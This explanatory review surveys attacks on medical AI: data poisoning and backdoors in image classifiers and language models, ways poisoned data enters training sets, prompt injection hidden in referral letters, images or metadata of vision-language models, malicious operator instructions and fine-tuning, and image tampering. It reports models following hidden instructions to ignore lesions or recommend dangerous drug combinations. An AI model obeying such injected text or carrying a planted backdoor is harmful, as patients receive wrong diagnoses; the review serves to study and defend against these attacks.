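The pattern on the moles is a trigger, so this attack is also a backdoor. Many backdoor attacks change the labels as well. For example, the attacker might copy some X-rays that show pneumonia, paste a small white square into a corner of each and label them "normal". Studies usually report the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, the attack success rate and the clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the model labels as the attacker intended, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger.

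### One optimisation inside another

A poisoner can only change the data, and has to predict what the training algorithm will make of them. As a formula, the poisoner wants to

choose *P* to maximise *G*(θ̂), where θ̂ = arg min Σ *L*(*f*(*x*; θ), *y*).

*P* is the set of poisoned examples. The part after "where" describes ordinary training. The sum is the total loss *L* over all training examples, clean and poisoned, and "arg min" means the parameters θ that make this total smallest. *G* measures what the attacker wants, such as the number of melanomas that the trained model classifies as benign. The attacker usually faces limits on *P*, such as a maximum number of examples.

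The developer solves the inner problem, and the attacker solves the outer one. To test one candidate set *P* exactly, the attacker would have to retrain the whole model, and a search could involve thousands of candidates. Attackers therefore approximate the answer with a substitute model, or skip the search and use a fixed method such as the white square.

### Ten cases that move a cut-off

The nested problem is easy to solve for a model with a single parameter. Suppose a model classifies lesions by diameter alone. The training set has 100 benign lesions with a mean of 4 mm and 100 malignant ones with a mean of 8 mm. Training sets the cut-off halfway between the two means, at 6 mm, so the model classifies a 6.2 mm lesion as malignant.

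An attacker now adds ten cases of 12 mm with the label "benign". The benign mean rises to

(100 × 4 + 10 × 12) / 110 ≈ 4.73 mm,

and the cut-off moves to (4.73 + 8) / 2 ≈ 6.36 mm. The model now calls the 6.2 mm lesion benign, although nobody has touched that patient's data.

The attacker needs only six of the ten cases, which would move the cut-off to 6.23 mm. Five would move it to 6.19 mm, just short of the target. But a 12 mm benign lesion is conspicuous in a group that averages 4 mm. With less suspicious cases of 8 mm, the attacker would need twelve. Correctly labelled cases can also cause a smaller shift. Ten real cancers of 12 mm would raise the malignant mean and move the cut-off to 6.18 mm.

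This kind of poisoning changes the answer for every lesion between the old cut-off and the new one, so a test with enough lesions in that size range would reveal it. Adding clean data also dilutes its effect. With 1,000 cases in each group instead of 100, the same ten additions would move the cut-off only to 6.04 mm.

### Why a backdoor hardly affects clean accuracy

A backdoor avoids the first weakness. Give the lesion model a second input, *m*, which is 1 if the image contains a certain mark and 0 if it does not. Suppose that after poisoning the model calls a lesion malignant when

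diameter − 20*m* > 6.

This is the same as the original rule for images without the mark. A 12 mm lesion with the mark scores −8, and the model classifies it as benign. Ordinary test images do not contain the mark, so the model's accuracy on them does not change.

The argument carries over to deep networks with one qualification. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, write the loss that a network minimises during backdoor training as two sums:

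Σ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over clean images + Σ *L*(*f*(*B*(*x*)), η(*y*)) over poisoned images.

*B* adds the trigger, and η(*y*) is the attacker's label. The first sum is the ordinary training loss, so the network still learns to recognise the disease. A large network can usually make both sums small at once because the trigger distinguishes the images in one sum from those in the other. Accuracy on clean images can still change a little because the two tasks share parameters. In label flipping, the sums conflict because similar images carry different labels and nothing in the images distinguishes them.

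*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Backdoors succeeded on 97 to 100% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.2 percentage points for digits. For clothing, it fell by at most 3.3 points, when 20% of the training data was poisoned. The models included logistic regression and random forests, so backdoors do not depend on deep networks.

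### Backdoors in medical image models

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, planted a backdoor in a 121-layer network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labeled for 14 diseases. The trigger was a black square of at most four by four pixels. Every training image with the trigger was labeled with only one disease, chosen by the attacker, so the backdoor made the network report a disease the patient did not have. A clinic could use such a backdoor to bill for unnecessary treatment.

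In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) used a backdoor that made a small network label X-rays showing pneumonia as normal when they had a white square in the corner. Tamang repeated each test five times with different random starting points.

| Experiment | Share poisoned | Attack success | Clean performance with poisoning | Clean performance without poisoning |
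|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues, 3 × 3 pixel trigger | 40% | 99.9% | AUROC 0.851 | AUROC 0.846 |
| Tamang | 1% | 98.9% | Accuracy 86.9% | Accuracy 86.6% |
| Tamang | 5% | 99.9% | Accuracy 86.2% | Accuracy 86.6% |
| Tamang | 10% | 100% | Accuracy 75.6% | Accuracy 86.6% |

The success rate makes the results of Nwadike and colleagues look more alarming than they are. To put a trigger in 40% of the training images, an attacker would need to control tens of thousands of X-rays, which only someone in charge of the dataset could do. The figures in the table are also the highest from any round of training. By the same measure, a network with no backdoor had a "success rate" of 57%, because at some point in training it also gave the chosen disease a probability above 0.6 on many images. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, the gap was wider, at 99.8% with the backdoor and 27% without it.

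They also tested how often an attacker could use the backdoor before the model's measured performance suffered. When one test image in a thousand contained the trigger, the AUROC was 0.85, the same as on clean images. When one in ten did, it fell to 0.76. A hospital that monitored only average performance would therefore miss an attacker who used the trigger rarely.

Tamang's attack needed much less data. The training set had 4,708 images, so 1% is about 47 X-rays. But the images were only 28 pixels wide, so the three-pixel square was plainly visible, as prominent as a 24-pixel square on an image 224 pixels wide. The drop in clean accuracy at 10% poisoning comes partly from one failed run, which Tamang could not explain. It scored 46.8%, worse than labeling every image "pneumonia". The other four runs averaged 82.8%, still below the unpoisoned model. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has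 good reason to poison as few images as possible.

Backdoors also work on models designed to be interpretable. *Birds look like cars* (2025) attacked PIP-Net models that classify skin lesions and bone X-rays. PIP-Net bases its answer on recognisable parts of an image. The attack used four triggers, each of which could appear in any corner of the image, and changed the answer for about 85% of images with a trigger.

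For tissue images, the newest attacks target foundation models that connect pictures with text. Such a model converts an image and the name of each possible diagnosis into lists of numbers, then picks the diagnosis whose list is most similar to the image's. Developers can adapt the model by prompt learning, in which they leave its parameters unchanged and train a few extra numbers, called a prompt, that they place before each diagnosis. Khan and colleagues build on a 2024 attack called BAPLe, which optimises the prompt and a faint noise trigger together. BAPLe succeeded on more than 90% of triggered images across several medical models without reducing accuracy on clean images.

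Khan and colleagues then moved poisoned prompts from one model to another, using four models and six collections of chest X-rays and tissue images. The backdoors transferred, but how well depended on the dataset and on which model the prompt came from. BAPLe's attacker both supplies the poisoned data and trains on it, so the 90% figure does not apply to someone who can only slip images into a hospital's archive.

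### Medical misinformation in training text

Language models learn from far larger and less controlled datasets than image classifiers do. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical statements.

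The attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* had no trigger. The researchers used an older commercial language model to write articles that contradicted accepted medicine, mixed them into the training text and trained new models with 1.3 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. They then gave the models openings such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks", and people judged whether the continuations were harmful. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the smallest share of false articles in the training text that significantly raised the rate of harmful continuations was 0.001%.

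Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* reports that, for vaccines, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens using 2,000 articles that cost US$5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The increase was small, so the headline's claim that "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised" is an exaggeration. Still, any increase for US$5 is a serious problem when a model answers medical questions for many people.

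The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on the benchmarks that developers routinely use, including multiple-choice questions from US and Indian medical examinations and questions about research abstracts. This is probably because the scores average over all of medicine. One benchmark has 1,273 questions, of which only a few could concern any one vaccine, so a model can repeat falsehoods about that vaccine and keep its score. The models also only had to choose between given answers on these tests, whereas the harm appeared in text they wrote freely.

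The experiment measured false medical statements, not wrong diagnoses. The models were far smaller than those in wide use in 2026, and the researchers had not trained them to follow instructions, which developers do before release. Such training might reduce the harm, although extra training on 16,407 medical questions and answers did not significantly reduce it in a more heavily poisoned model.

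### Does the number of poisoned documents matter, or their share?

In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, a model trained on a hundred times as much text would require a hundred times as much poison. But in October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that for some backdoors, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

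Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 such documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the models produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

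The same pattern appeared in two other tests. In one, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. In the other, it made models comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

This seems to contradict the lesion example, in which more clean data weakened the poison. The difference is probably that every correctly labelled benign lesion pulls the mean back towards 4 mm, whereas clean documents almost never contain the trigger phrase and so do little to weaken the backdoor. If so, the finding applies best to backdoors with rare triggers. Training text contains many true claims about vaccines that counteract false ones, so a fixed number of false articles may not be enough as the training text grows.

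None of these experiments tested diagnosis. Souly and colleagues also did not establish whether the backdoors would survive the full process of turning a raw language model into an assistant. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text.

### Where poisoned data could enter

Many developers train on the same public datasets, so one poisoned collection could affect many models. Image collections are fairly hard to poison once they are public. Curators usually release them in a fixed form, so an attacker would have to alter the collection before its release or persuade developers to download an altered copy. Web text is easier to poison. In the supplement to their study, Alber and colleagues class general web crawls, comment sites and YouTube subtitles as open to tampering, and archives such as PubMed as stable because a public institution oversees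 them. Even moderated sites are vulnerable, since someone can edit a Wikipedia article just before a developer copies it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way.

An outside contractor hired to label training data controls the labels but normally not the images. A dishonest contractor could flip labels or use something already in the images as a trigger. For example, if one hospital's scanner prints a distinctive mark, the contractor could label every pneumonia image with that mark as normal. A second reader who checked a random sample would have a good chance of noticing many changed labels, but a poor chance of noticing only fifty in a set of many thousands.

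When developers regularly retrain a model on clinical records, attackers get repeated chances to tamper with its training data. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, point out that radiology technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators can all add to these records as part of their jobs. An attacker in one of these roles would not need to break into the system or know the model's parameters, but the system would normally record who made each entry.

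In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which averages them. A dishonest hospital can poison its own data or edit its parameter changes directly. With 50 hospitals of equal weight, one hospital's changes count for 2% of the average, but that hospital could multiply its changes by 50 to compensate unless the server limited their size. The other hospitals cannot inspect the dishonest hospital's images, because federated learning is meant to keep them private. Abtahi and colleagues conclude that federated learning can make poisoning easier to carry out and harder to trace.

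An attacker can reach the most hospitals at once by poisoning a base model that they download. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that researchers share trained language models because training one from scratch is expensive, and clinical teams then adapt them to tasks such as summarising notes. A hospital that downloads a poisoned model may inherit the backdoor even if its own data are clean. The same applies to the small prompts that Khan and colleagues studied, which an attacker could upload to a public repository such as Hugging Face. But the attacker cannot control whether the hospital trains the model further, which can weaken a backdoor, or uses it for a task in which the trigger never appears.

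### How far the hospital scenarios go beyond the evidence

Abtahi and colleagues draw on 41 security studies and conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a medical AI system, whatever the size of its training set. They describe eight hypothetical attacks, on targets that range from a pneumonia detector to the allocation of organs for transplant, but carried out no attacks themselves. They rate their confidence in five as medium, meaning that studies in related fields support them, and in three as low. None is rated high, which would require direct evidence from health care. An earlier version, the preprint *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (2025), presented the same scenarios without these ratings.

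In the radiology scenario, an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and the model begins to miss pneumonia in one demographic group. The claim that so few would be enough rests largely on Souly and colleagues, who studied text. The support is weaker for medical images. The main reference for image networks is a general paper on backdoors from 2019, and the one for vision transformers dates from 2018, two years before researchers introduced that architecture. Tamang showed with 47 poisoned X-rays that a small number can be enough in a small training set. Testing the claim would require enlarging the training set while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed, which neither Tamang nor Nwadike and colleagues did.

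The scenario also uses a different trigger from the experiments. Clean X-rays never contain the experiments' white square, but they do include patients from the targeted group. If that group accounted for 10% of a million images and 5% of its images showed pneumonia, the training set would contain 5,000 correctly labelled pneumonia cases from the group alongside 250 poisoned ones. The attack would then resemble the moved cut-off more than a backdoor, and clean data would dilute it. An insider could avoid this by adding a rare mark to the poisoned images, but would then have to add the same mark to each later patient's scan.

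In another scenario, 200 to 500 people visit clinics and report scripted symptoms, so that their false histories enter the records a hospital later uses to train its models. Abtahi and colleagues call this idea unprecedented and give it a low confidence rating. They estimate that it would cost at least $20,000 in one passage and at least $50,000 in another. Their estimates of how long each attack would go unnoticed, often 6 to 12 months or more, are also expert judgements, because they had no real cases to measure.

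## Can diagnostic systems built on language models be misled too?

A classifier takes an X-ray and returns a score for each of its fixed categories, while a vision-language model takes text and images together and returns text. A clinician can give the vision-language model an X-ray, the referral letter and a question, and receive a written diagnosis with reasons. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reported that a diagnostic system built on language models solved 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials.

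A diagnostic system built on a language model is open to the same attacks as an image classifier, because it also processes images with a neural network. It also reads text, so an attacker can try to mislead it with a sentence.

### From image to written answer

Most vision-language models have three parts, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, describe. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A projector converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the question, the notes and the converted image together and writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is

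Pr(*y* | *I*, *x*) = Pr(*y*₁ | *I*, *x*) × Pr(*y*₂ | *I*, *x*, *y*₁) × Pr(*y*₃ | *I*, *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Here *I* is the image, *x* is all the text the model receives, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. The vertical bar means "given".

The text *x* appears in every term, so anyone who can add to it can influence the whole answer without knowing the model's parameters. Each token also depends on the tokens before it. If an answer begins "No pneumothorax", the model will tend to continue with findings that fit, so an answer with a wrong diagnosis can also include false evidence to support it. A language model can also make more kinds of errors than a classifier. It might leave out a finding, add a false one or recommend an unnecessary scan.

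Attacks are harder to measure when a diagnostic system writes text instead of choosing a label. A program can check a label against the correct one, but deciding whether a paragraph is clinically wrong takes judgment. Researchers often use another language model for this, which can also make mistakes.

### Instructions hidden in a patient's file

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. Suppose a referral letter contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI system to report the lungs as normal. The radiologist can't see the instruction, but the hospital's software passes it to the model with the rest of the letter. Developers train models to give some instructions priority over others, but the hidden instruction still reaches the model in the same stream of tokens as the hospital's question.

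In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) list other places to hide instructions, including characters that take up no space on the screen, a file's metadata and the image itself. The attacker might work for an outside imaging provider that sends scans to the hospital, or might get a malicious browser extension onto a clinician's computer.

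An injected sentence influences the model through its meaning, so the attacker doesn't need gradients or a substitute model and can try the same sentence on many systems. But anyone who finds the sentence can see what the attacker wanted, whereas a faint noise pattern reveals very little.

Clusmann and colleagues tested the method on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They used three each of CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides. They asked four general-purpose models to describe each image, then repeated the request with an instruction to ignore the lesion. They put this instruction in the prompt, in the image, or in another image shown just before it. In images, the lettering was conspicuous, faint or tiny. They made 594 attacks in all.

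In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) used 100 surgical and endoscopic video clips for eight tasks, including detecting bleeding, polyps and surgical needles. The table combines the results of the two studies. The cancer figures are averages over all the hiding places, and the video figures are for misleading text in the prompt.

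| Model | Released | Task | Correct without injection | Correct with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | Detecting cancer | 65% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | Detecting cancer | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Detecting cancer | 78% | 11% |
| Reka Core | 2024 | Detecting cancer | 59% | 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | Surgical video | 74% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Surgical video | 80% | 45% |
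| o4-mini-high | 2025 | Surgical video | 65% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 2025 | Surgical video | 70% | 21% |

Every model performed much worse in the cancer study, but all the images showed cancer, so the study could not test whether an injection can also cause a false alarm. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues did test this, using ten clips with bleeding and ten without. A caption that falsely reported bleeding throughout the clip reduced accuracy on the clips without bleeding from 90% to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70% to 3% for Qwen 2.5-VL. A caption that falsely denied bleeding reduced accuracy on the clips with bleeding from 100% to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 42% for Qwen 2.5-VL.

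An attack is more dangerous if staff can't see the text. In the cancer study, faint or tiny lettering misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as often as conspicuous lettering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed fewer lesions with faint lettering (33%) than with conspicuous lettering (58%). In the surgical study, text that imitated a device's on-screen information misled o4-mini-high as often as an obvious caption did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 93% of the bleeding clips right. Captions shown only briefly at the start or end of a clip were also less effective than captions that stayed on screen.

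Clusmann and colleagues tried some simple safeguards. Telling the model to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%, but did not help the other three models. Having a second copy of the model look for malicious content did not help either.

### Wrong suggestions without a command

Text can mislead a model even if it contains no instruction. Doctors often mention a suspected diagnosis when they request a scan, and the model may rely on that suggestion more than on the image.

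*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) tested whether a diagnosis suggested in the prompt could mislead GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model released in 2026, and Neuro-VL, a specialist model for brain scans. GPT-5.4 succeeded 99.6% of the time when the suggested diagnosis was correct, but only 44.5% when it was wrong. Neuro-VL's success rate fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%. A model that ignored the scan and always repeated the suggestion would score 100% in the first test and 0% in the second. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score may therefore be partly due to the correct diagnosis in the prompt, and Neuro-VL's smaller drop is better evidence that it used the scan.

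Park and Park (2026), in *When Prompts Mislead*, found a similar weakness in FundusExpert-1B, a small open model for eye disease. The model had to tell bleeding in the retina from drusen, which are yellowish deposits. With an outline drawn around the lesion, it was right 75% of the time. When the researchers added text that contradicted the outline, accuracy fell to 46%, and it was lower still when they also asked the model to reason step by step. They tested only one model on one dataset.

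Both experiments imitate mistakes that honest clinicians could make. An attacker could write the same sentences on purpose, and software that looks for hidden commands would probably miss them because they are ordinary clinical statements.

### Tampering with the system itself

A dishonest supplier, or an insider at an honest one, could alter the system before a hospital uses it. Many products add standing instructions to each question. Clinicians normally can't see these instructions, and the attacker could change them. The attacker could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and include harmful answers in that set.

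Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested both kinds of attack on text-only language models. They used summaries of 1,200 patient notes from a hospital's critical care units, 1,000 for fine-tuning and 200 for testing. The models had to decide whether to recommend a Covid-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. The attacks were meant to make the models discourage vaccination, order needless scans, and prescribe ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding.

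The table gives the results for GPT-4o, in a version from May 2024.

| Recommendation | Original model | With malicious instructions | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

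The other models changed in the same direction, including GPT-4, the medical model PMC-Llama and several versions of Meta's downloadable Llama model. With malicious instructions, Llama 3.3 70B recommended the dangerous combination for 86% of patients, compared with 3% without them.

The results for malicious instructions are less surprising than they look, because developers train models to follow their operators. Yang and colleagues also call this method prompt injection, but the instructions to add both drugs whatever the patient's condition came from the system's operator, not from a patient's file. PMC-Llama was the most resistant, recommending the combination for only 11% of patients, and the researchers attribute this to its difficulty in following instructions. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the danger of an untrustworthy supplier than of how well a model understands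 medicine. The "diagnosis" task was to list tests, so none of these figures is a rate of misdiagnosis.

An attack through fine-tuning is harder to detect because it leaves no malicious text. Yang and colleagues checked whether it could be detected from a model's general medical performance. For each of the three tasks, they used three standard sets of medical questions to compare a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on clean answers with one fine-tuned entirely on poisoned answers. The poisoned model scored lower in six of the nine comparisons, by at most 6.5 percentage points, and higher in the other three.

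They conclude that performance stayed at the same level. This is a slight overstatement, because two of the drops, of 3.7 and 6.5 points, were more than three times their standard error and so are unlikely to be chance. But a hospital would rarely have a clean version of the same model to compare with, and the poisoned models' scores would not look suspicious on their own. Alber and colleagues also found that standard benchmarks did not detect the damage from poisoned training text.

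This attack needed far more poisoned data than the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. Harmful answers increased with the share of poisoned examples, and for CT scans and X-rays they levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. The attack probably needed more poisoned data because it had no trigger, so clean answers diluted its effect.

An attacker with a copy of the model can also edit its parameters directly. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* described how changing 1.1% of a model's parameters could plant false medical facts. The researchers tested 1,025 such facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

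### Invisible changes that transfer to commercial models

An attacker can also perturb the image and leave the text unchanged. The developers of commercial models such as GPT and Gemini keep the parameters secret, so an outsider has to design the perturbation on a public encoder and rely on it also working on the commercial model. A common choice of encoder is CLIP, which matches pictures with captions.

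Perturbations made this way often fail because different models rely on different parts of an image. Zhang, Bai and colleagues therefore use CLIP to find the image patches most strongly associated with a short caption. They allow larger changes in those patches than elsewhere, with an average budget of 8/255 per pixel. They then run PGD for 100 steps to make the image's features differ as much as possible from those of the caption and the original image. The attack never queries the target model.

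Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried this attack on GPT-4.1, released in 2025, using 100 chest X-rays divided evenly among normal lungs, Covid-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity, a general term for abnormal cloudy areas. GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61% of the altered X-rays. But the researchers do not report how many of the original X-rays it misdiagnosed, so the figure does not show how many errors the attack caused. Someone guessing at random among the four categories would be wrong 75% of the time. The categories are also hard to tell apart, as the researchers acknowledge for lung opacity and Covid-19.

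They illustrate the attack with one X-ray that GPT-4.1 first correctly labeled as lung opacity. After the attack, the model answered "COVID-19" with high confidence and described findings to match. This example shows what kind of error can occur, but not how often it does.

Their tests on everyday pictures are easier to interpret. When GPT-4o sorted small images into ten categories, it misclassified 2% of the originals, and the attack succeeded on 32%. When it wrote captions for photographs, the attack succeeded on 17%. The attack succeeded more often on X-rays with the same settings, so either medical images are easier to attack, as Ma and colleagues found for classifiers, or GPT-4.1 would have misdiagnosed many of the X-rays without the attack.

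A stronger version of the attack uses three CLIP encoders at once and randomly transforms the image during the search. It caused the commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 to write wrong captions for 80% and 82% of photographs, respectively, as judged by another AI model. The test did not measure how often the attack would cause a wrong diagnosis.

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for medical images. Software first outlines the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis. The attack then alters ten square patches outside that area, by up to 16/255 per pixel. These changes are meant to make the patches resemble an image containing a written false diagnosis, and to shift the model's attention from the lesion to the background.

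They tested it on 1,000 medical images and six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025. An OpenAI model compared the answers to the original and altered images and scored how far the medical findings had shifted. The scores, which are not misdiagnosis rates, were 0.79 for InternVL and 0.75 for Qwen 2.5-VL, two open models, and just under 0.5 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

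The examples they print are more alarming. In one, a report of a possible brain tumour became a report of a normal scan. But these are individual cases that the researchers selected. Their claim that the changes are imperceptible is also doubtful. Three medical interns rated the quality of the altered images at an average of 3.5 out of 5, where 3 meant noticeable changes and 5 meant looking the same as the original.

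### Do newer models resist better?

Gemini provides the clearest evidence of improvement, because Zhang, Qadir and colleagues tested two generations of the model on the same clips. With a misleading caption on screen throughout, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 22% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was still right only 50% of the time. The newer model sometimes warned that the caption did not fit the video.

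Other comparisons show no improvement in newer models. Yang and colleagues found GPT-4o no more resistant than GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 70B more vulnerable than the Llama 2 models. They suggest this is because newer models still share the same basic architecture. Newer models may also follow instructions more reliably, including malicious ones. GPT-5.4 did no better against altered photographs than GPT-4o, which is about two years older.

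Ghosh and colleagues argue that models trained to reason before answering are more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1, a medical reasoning model, had lower scores than the open general-purpose models. But the models also differed in size, training and vision encoder, so reasoning may not be the cause. With a false caption on screen, asking models to reason step by step about surgical bleeding raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

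Zhang, Qadir and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning. The false caption led the models to misjudge details such as the blood's flow and quantity before they reached a conclusion. From this, the researchers infer that the attack disrupts the models' perception of the video. But the models may instead have accepted the caption and then written reasons to fit it, and the written reasoning would look the same in either case.

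GPT-5.4 is the newest general-purpose model in these studies, and developers released stronger ones later in 2026. The medical test of GPT-5.4 used wrong suggestions, not hidden commands, so the results for prompt injection in medical images and video come only from models released in 2024 and 2025.

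## Would a doctor notice?

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews clinical trials of diagnostic AI, and in most of them a doctor still made the final decision. In that arrangement, an attack on the model would harm a patient only if the doctor failed to correct the error.

What the doctor has to notice depends on the attack. After evidence tampering, the image shows false anatomy, so the doctor has to notice that someone altered it. In an evasion attack, a collapsed lung is still visible on the X-ray, and the doctor only has to read it correctly despite the model's wrong answer. If someone has poisoned the model or changed its instructions, a correct reading protects that patient, but the hospital will keep using the model until somebody realises it is compromised.

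### Cancers added to and removed from CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds lung cancer to a CT scan or removes it. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre and uses the first network to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One version, trained on large nodules (lumps in the lung), fills the gap with a nodule, and another, trained on tiny benign nodules, fills it with healthy-looking lung. The researchers used a free public collection of 888 scans and later released their code.

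Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 70 tampered scans and 30 authentic ones. They spent about ten minutes on each scan. For the first 80 scans, they did not know the purpose of the experiment. Before the last 20, the researchers explained the attack and asked them to point out fake and removed nodules.

Before the warning, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases where the software had added it. They found no cancer in 94% of the cases where the software had removed it. The 94% may be slightly too high, because the paper's counts for the individual radiologists add up to 81 of 90 readings, or 90%. The radiologists thought all the added cancers needed follow-up and a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some noise where the software had removed a nodule. Carelessness doesn't explain these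 results, since the three made only one mistake in 60 readings of authentic scans.

After the warning, the radiologists were still wrong about 60% of the added cancers (9 of 15 readings) and 87% of the removed ones (13 of 15), based on only five scans of each kind. The warning seems to have helped with added cancers, partly because one radiologist spotted a pattern that revealed several of them. It helped much less with removals, where a successful removal leaves little to examine. The radiologists recognised only 2 of 30 removed nodules, and five times they thought someone had removed a nodule where nobody had.

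Mirsky and colleagues also gave the scans to a lung-cancer screening model that had won a US$1 million competition in 2017. They write that it misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been tampered with, but in their detailed results for the first 80 scans, it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose nodules the software had removed from the scans.

The model and the radiologists made the same errors because they were looking at the same false evidence. Their reading of the forged scan was reasonable, so looking again would not have helped much. A second opinion might not have helped either, because the three radiologists and the model agreed closely (0.84, where 1 is perfect), and a hospital could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

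The quality of the forgery matters. For comparison, the researchers used a cruder program that pasted nodules from other patients into ten scans without matching them to the surrounding tissue. One of the radiologists, who knew that some scans were fake, identified all ten but also called three of ten authentic scans fake.

With a hospital's permission, the researchers then tested whether an intruder could reach its scans. They gained access to the radiology network and intercepted a scan of a medical dummy on its way from the scanner to the archive. The hospital did not encrypt this traffic, so an intruder could have altered the scan before any radiologist saw it. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the hospital and its software supplier. This test was separate from the reading experiment, in which the radiologists read scans from the public collection and treated no patients.

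### Can radiologists learn to recognise altered images?

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested this with mammograms, or breast X-rays. The study used GANs to insert cancerous tissue into normal images and remove it from images that showed cancer. Its classifier (AUROC 0.82) diagnosed 363 of the original test images correctly but misdiagnosed the altered versions of 251 of them (69%). Removing cancer fooled the classifier on 42 of 44 images, and adding it did so on 209 of 319. The classifier already missed 40% of the cancers in unaltered images, which makes the high success rate for removals less surprising.

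Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether images were genuine, without having to make a diagnosis. They first saw 436 images, half of them fake. They then trained on 100 examples, each showing side by side a genuine image, its altered version and the difference between the two. After this training, they judged 440 new images, again half fake.

| Experience in breast imaging | Fakes identified, before → after training | Genuine images recognised, before → after | All images judged correctly, before → after |
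|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

Before training, the radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes, and the more experienced ones were not consistently better. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training showed promise, but only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved overall. The one with 13 years became more suspicious of all the images, so accuracy rose on fakes and fell by a similar amount on genuine images. The least experienced radiologist got worse. The training was very basic, with no explanations or feedback, so a more thorough course might help more.

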